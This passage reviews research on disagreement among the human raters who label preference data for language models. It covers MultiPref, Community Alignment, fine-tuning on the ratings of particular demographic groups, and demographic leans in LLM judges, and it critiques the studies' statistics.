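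The researchers read samples of pairs that divided raters and sorted the likely reasons into ten categories, several of which could apply to one pair. In MultiPref, length was a factor in 38% of the pairs they classified. Ambiguous requests, formatting, and differences between two refusals were each a factor in 20%, and errors in the answers were a factor in only 14%. Three of the researchers classified the same pairs independently and agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68.

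Zhang and colleagues infer that most disagreement comes from personal taste, not raters' mistakes. Their evidence is indirect because they inferred the reasons from the texts and did not ask the raters. They also classified only pairs on which raters disagreed. Chatbot answers often differ in length even when raters agree, so a careless rater could create a "length" disagreement by clicking the wrong button. Classifying a sample of pairs on which raters agreed in the same way would show whether differences in length are more common when raters disagree.

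### Reward models that miss the split

A reward model should ideally give two answers similar rewards when annotators disagree about which is better, whatever the reason for the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this by training Bradley–Terry models based on Llama 3 8B and checking them on 500 held-out MultiPref pairs. They trained one version on the majority vote for each pair and another on every individual vote.

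They then asked how well the gap between the rewards for two answers indicates whether raters disagreed. Given one pair that sharply divided raters and one on which they agreed, a useful reward model would usually give the divided pair the smaller gap. Guessing which pair was divided would be right half the time.

| Reward model | How often the divided pair gets the smaller gap | Accuracy in predicting raters' choices |
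|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| Trained on all votes | 43.8% | 64.8% |
| Trained to predict an average and a spread | 61.5%* | 66.4% |

*This model's score also uses the predicted spread.*

Both standard models did slightly worse than guessing. Two much larger public reward models did no better, at 49.4% and 40.0%. Training on all votes made the model less confident in general, but not about divided pairs in particular. On pairs where raters agreed, the average probability it gave the preferred answer fell from 79% to 67%. Keeping minority votes in the data is therefore not enough, because the model has to predict disagreement about a new pair from the text alone.

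The third model in the table does this better because it predicts a bell curve of rewards for each answer. A wide curve means the model predicts that people will value the answer very differently. During training, a difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model learns to match the share of raters who gave each label. It can flag a pair as divided when the curves are wide and their averages are close together. At 61.5%, it is still a rough detector, but it predicts raters' choices as well as the standard models do.

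LLM judges, which are language models used in place of human raters, also failed to detect disagreement. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided raters and 73.1% of the pairs where raters agreed on a preference, so a developer relying on it would see a clear winner in most of the pairs that divided people.

### Crowdworkers and experts

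Jha used the same dataset to ask whether it matters which group a developer hires. Each group had only two raters per pair, so there was often no majority label, and the two experts disagreed on about half of the pairs. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups' labels differed on 23.6% of these pairs, and on 9.2% (about 265 pairs) the groups chose opposite winners.

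Those 265 pairs make up only 2.5% of the full dataset, and they do not prove that experts and crowdworkers have different tastes. If four similar people split two against two and are divided at random into two groups of two, there is a one in three chance that the members of each group will agree with each other and disagree with the other group. Jha does not compare the result with such random groupings, so the 9.2% shows how much a label can depend on the individuals hired, but not how much of that comes from expertise.

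Despite the disagreements, the six models ranked in the same order whether Jha used the crowdworkers' labels or the experts'. One reason is that a model that loses some contests when the raters change will win others, so its win rate changes much less than the labels on individual pairs. A single model's win rate typically shifted by 1.9 percentage points, and the difference between two models' win rates by 2.6 points.

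The other reason is that six models leave wide gaps. Two neighbours swap places only if the change of raters moves them by more than the distance between them. Jha estimated how often this would happen if more models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one pair swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
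| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

The calculation treats swaps between neighbouring models as independent. With a gap of 4.0 points, each pair has about a 6% chance of swapping, so the chance of at least one swap among five pairs is roughly 28%. A longer ranking has more pairs and smaller gaps, so some change is almost certain, though it may be a small one, such as the twelfth and thirteenth models trading places.

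Even the six-model result looks lucky. The real gaps were uneven, at 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and Jha gives the closest pair a 38% chance of swapping, which already exceeds the 28% in the table. Applying the same formula to all the real gaps gives about a 60% chance of at least one swap. Jha does not make this calculation, which is rough and relies on shifts measured in only six models. Jha also got 28% by resampling the real pairs, but that tests how stable the observed rankings are, not how they would change with new raters. Jha's advice that a six-model ranking is safe to report therefore seems too generous.

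Even a stable ranking is of little help to someone training a reward model, which learns from individual pairs. The choice of raters also affects how good an LLM judge appears to be. All three judges that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Developers who report that a judge "agrees with humans" should specify who the raters were.

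### Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a newer dataset that records raters' backgrounds, as PRISM does, and also has several raters per question. Meta released it with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The typical participant held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. The raters came from an unnamed data labelling platform, so the dataset is included here as a comparison and not as evidence about Prolific.

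The Meta researchers also found that PRISM's answers were too alike, a weakness that recruiting more people would not fix. Someone who wants a religious response to a bereavement cannot express that preference if all four models give secular advice. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o relabel PRISM's answers according to four sets of values, including traditional and secular ones, and then trained models to follow each set. The fine-tuned models beat their starting versions only about half the time, as expected by chance. When the researchers replaced PRISM's answers with sets that one model had written to "represent diverse values", the win rates rose to between 70% and 90%. Because GPT-4o supplied the labels in both cases, the difference came from the answers rather than the raters.

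## Experiments that train models on the ratings or compare models with them

PRISM's simulation let groups choose among finished models, so it could not show how a group's ratings change a model during training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. Between September 2024 and January 2025, they recruited people through Prolific and removed about a quarter of them for failing attention checks, rushing or giving uniform ratings. That left 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

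A small chatbot without safety training wrote all 1,761 answers in response to prompts about gender. It was sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. About three people rated each answer, and for 85% of the answers they did not all choose the same point on the five-point scale.

Some of the published group differences are easy to misread because they are differences in odds. The paper reports that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. If 30% of women call an answer toxic, the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Lowering those odds by 18% gives 0.35, which means about 26% of men would call it toxic. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher for Black than for White participants, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The regression accounts for several ratings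 coming from one person, and seven of its 70 comparisons had a p-value of 0.01 or less, when fewer than one would be expected by chance.

### Fine-tuning on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models on the ratings of one group at a time. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and their makers had removed the usual safety training. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to favour the higher-rated of two answers without using a reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each of the tuned models' answers a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and a yes or no for emotional awareness.

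| Ratings used in training | Quality scored | Difference between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals' rather than conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White rather than Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women's rather than men's | Toxicity | -0.035 |

A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini judged about five more answers per hundred to be emotionally aware. Oddly, models scored lower when trained on ratings from the groups that had rated emotional awareness higher. Leniency alone should not cause this, because a rater who adds a point to every answer leaves their order unchanged, and DPO learns from the order. The groups may have ranked the answers differently, or GPT-4o-mini may rank them more like White and liberal participants do.

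Another possible cause is that the two samples of ratings covered different answers. Each group contributed the same number of ratings, so sample size is not the cause. But the study had only 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness and so covered roughly a third of the answers. A random sample of White participants' ratings of the same size would also cover about a third, and mostly different ones. Unless the researchers matched the answers, which they do not mention, the two models learned from different texts as well as different people.

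The reported p-values, between 0.001 and 0.010, reflect how much the effect varied across the seven models and their outputs. They do not account for chance differences between the two samples of ratings, because all seven models were trained on the same two samples. Training on two random samples of the same size from White participants' ratings would show how large a difference can arise when the group stays the same.

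### Disagreement or more information

Ali and colleagues trained the models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and report that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. In the last row of the table, the number of ratings or labels is estimated from the 85% rate of disagreement. The number of training pairs built from each version may also differ.

| Treatment of the ratings | Ratings or labels left | Change in toxicity |
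|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | -0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | -0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | -0.158 |
| One rater's rating per answer | 1,761 | -0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | about 260 | -0.039 |

The result for averaging complicates this claim. Averaging erases disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 produce the same 3 as two ratings of 3, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Both methods use every rater's judgment.

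Majority voting on this scale often discards that information. With about three raters and five points, many votes end in a tie. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 5, for example, the computer picks one at random under the rule in the extended version, whereas their average rounds to 3. The "majority" is therefore often one person's opinion, which would explain why majority voting barely beat using a single rating.

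Single ratings are also noisy. Alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among both men and women. If that is the reliability of one rating, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.65, by the formula used earlier for POPQUORN. The advantage of averaging could therefore come from less noisy labels rather than from any special value in disagreement.

The aggregation methods also leave different amounts of training data, which makes them hard to compare. Keeping every rating leaves three times as many examples as averaging does, and about 20 times as many as requiring full agreement. The researchers used equal amounts of data when they compared groups, but the extended version describes no such control for aggregation. A fair test would give every method the same number of training examples. The poor result for full agreement, in particular, is weak evidence about the value of consensus, because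 so few answers remained.

The comparison between averaging and majority voting is cleaner, because both leave one label per answer. The difference of 0.071 is twice the effect of replacing men's ratings with women's on the same toxicity scale. Developers who are concerned about whose ratings they use therefore have at least as much reason to consider how they combine the ratings.

The rating scale and training method also affected the results. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. The researchers made the shorter scales by converting the original ratings, and they dropped neutral ratings from the yes-or-no version, which again left it with less data. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, cut it by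 only 0.020.

Training only on ratings of emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.146, almost as much as training on the majority vote about toxicity. Much of the improvement may therefore come from steering an uncensored model towards answers that people generally like, whichever quality they are rating.

### Whose judgments an LLM judge reproduces

All these results depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores. Two experts checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with it 85% of the time on average, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be between 75% and 95%. Random errors in the scores would largely average out, but a consistent bias towards one group's view would favour the model trained on that group's ratings.

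Suppose White raters would call 60 of model A's 100 answers emotionally aware and 55 of model B's, while Black raters would say the reverse. An LLM judge that follows White raters would put A ahead by 0.05, and one that follows Black raters would put B ahead by the same amount. Ali and colleagues report differences of this size, so it matters whether LLM judges lean towards particular groups.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models for such a lean. Two of their three tasks use POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings; the third, on how intimate tweets are, serves as a comparison. They asked each model to rate a text, recorded the probability it gave to each of the five possible answers, and compared these probabilities with the distribution of ratings from each demographic group. They left out groups with too few raters, including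 Hispanic people, whose offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN had differed most from those of Asian raters.

Comparing the full distributions of ratings shows differences that averages don't. For one comment about abortion laws, four men gave ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the women disagreed far more.

The similarity score measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the model's spread into the group's:

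similarity = 1 - (distance moved / 4)

The 4 is the largest possible distance on a five-point scale. Suppose half of a group chooses 2 and half chooses 3, while the model puts all its probability on 3. Half of the probability must move one step, so the distance is 0.5 and the similarity is 0.875. If the model puts all its probability on 5 instead, half must move two steps and half three, so the distance is 2.5 and the similarity is 0.375.

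When not told whose view to take, models came closest overall to White and college-educated raters. Their similarity to White raters exceeded their similarity to Black raters by an average of 0.089 for base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. The second gap is equivalent to moving 19% of the probability by one step on the rating scale. Gender made almost no difference. The pattern was weaker for offensiveness, where three of the 12 instruction-tuned models did not match White raters better than Black raters, and nine were closest to people with a high school education or less.

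### Whether the gaps survive

These raw gaps are partly an effect of how many people rated each text. Suppose two groups hold identical views, with half of each group choosing 2 and half choosing 3, and a model predicts this split exactly. The model scores 1 against a large sample from the first group. If only one member of the second group rated the text, the model scores 0.875 against that group, whether the rater chose 2 or 3. The gap of 0.125 is larger than either of the reported ones, although the groups do not differ. This is a serious concern in POPQUORN, where White raters far outnumber Black raters.

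Occhipinti and colleagues tested for it by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and repeating the comparison 20 times. Most of the gap in the base models disappeared, and in a few of them it reversed. The racial gap also shrank in the instruction-tuned models but remained in all of them. The results were similar when they checked only whether the model's most likely answer was also the group's most common one. The instruction-tuned models therefore do seem to match White raters more closely, but 0.047 overstates the difference.

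Brown and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing models with individual raters. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. On both POPQUORN tasks, the models tended to agree more with White raters, though not every difference was significant. On a set of toxicity ratings from volunteers on a research website, the models agreed more with non-White raters. All the leans were small, with estimates from 0.46 to 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 means no lean. Disagreement among the human raters predicted a model's agreement far better than any demographic trait did.

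GPT-4o-mini's closer agreement with White raters may therefore be partly specific to POPQUORN and its Prolific sample, and cannot be assumed to hold on every task. None of these studies tested it on emotional awareness, the quality for which Ali and colleagues reported their ethnicity result. The evidence on toxicity is more direct but mixed. GPT-4o-mini agreed less with men than with other raters on POPQUORN's offensiveness task and on the volunteers' toxicity ratings, but more with men on a set of Wikipedia comments. If it agreed less with men when scoring the models, its scores would favour those trained on women's ratings. This could account for some of the 0.035 difference, but finding out how much would require men and women to rate the models' outputs themselves.

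### Telling a judge whom to imitate

Occhipinti and colleagues told the judge model whose view to take, adding a line such as "you are White" to the prompt, and measured whether its ratings moved closer to that group's. Most base models moved closer, but only by 0.014 on average. Instruction-tuned models showed almost no average change, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. On offensiveness, naming Black raters lowered the similarity to their actual ratings by 0.074, and naming Black women lowered it by 0.087.

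The next table shows what happened to the instruction-tuned models' average offensiveness ratings, converted to points on the five-point scale.

| Group named | Group's actual difference from all raters | Change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| White | -0.07 | -0.10 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Asian | -0.01 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.02 | -0.02 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |

The models treated women as more easily offended than everyone else, though the women in the data were not. For Black raters, the models' ratings moved in the right direction but too far. This overshoot cannot fully explain the loss of similarity, because a model that started at the overall human average would still end closer to Black raters' ratings, at 0.11 points too high instead of 0.21 points too low. Most of the loss must come from where the models started or how they spread their probabilities.

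The starting point also matters for politeness. Models rated emails as much less polite than people did, and naming a group usually raised the ratings and brought them closer to the human ones. But only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that group's ratings actually differed. A developer who looked only at similarity to human ratings could mistake this general correction for accurate modeling of the group.

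Some of the change in ratings might occur with any personal detail. To test this, Schäfer and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude some profiles with irrelevant facts, such as a zodiac sign or a house number, and others with real demographic traits. They report notable effects of gender, race and age. Occhipinti and colleagues did not test irrelevant profiles. Doing so would help show how much of the rise in offensiveness ratings comes from the named group and how much from having a profile.

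### Many raters for each answer

Much of this work uses one to three raters from a group, which is barely enough to show how that group divides. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 ratings for each item, 31,250 in total. Their questions come from Infinity-Chat, a set of real requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". People scored 750 answers from 1 to 5 and compared 500 pairs. The main text doesn't name a recruitment platform, so this report uses the ratings only as a comparison, not as evidence about Prolific raters.

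Jiang and colleagues compared the average human rating with scores from six reward models and four LLM judges. They also compared it with scores from 56 language models, using the probability each model assigned to an answer as the score. All three kinds of score agreed less closely with human ratings on answers people disagreed about and on answers of similar quality.

Part of this decline occurs because correlations are lower among items of similar quality, even when a judge's errors stay the same size. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.60 with human averages across all answers. If a researcher keeps only a set of answers whose averages have half the standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.35. Pairs on which people split evenly have the same problem, because their average preference is close to zero by definition. The MultiPref results are more direct evidence that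 reward models miss disagreement.

The same paper adds to the evidence that the answers raters are shown can limit what they can express. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared time to a river, and most of the rest compared it to a weaver. If 25 people choose between two river metaphors, their choices provide little information about which metaphors they would have liked.

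### Routes into deployed systems

The models in these experiments were mostly small, and outsiders cannot infer whose ratings trained a commercial chatbot from a lean in an open 8-billion-parameter model. To learn that, they depend on what developers disclose. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) surveys how research papers from 2018 to 2025 describe their annotators. It records where researchers recruited annotators, whether they screened them, what they paid and whether they discuss nationality, all of which are useful to look for in developers' disclosures.

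In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI report that they hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and Scale AI to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. These raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. For *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recruited raters through MTurk and Upwork. Neither paper names Prolific, and Prolific's marketing to AI developers cannot show that its raters influenced a particular model.

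Public judgments can also reach a model through its written rules. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people how its models should behave, then edited its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it intends them to behave. This example is also included for comparison, not as evidence about Prolific. Anyone can see what changed between two versions of the document, which is impossible with the thousands of choices inside a reward model. But OpenAI decided which of the public's views to include.
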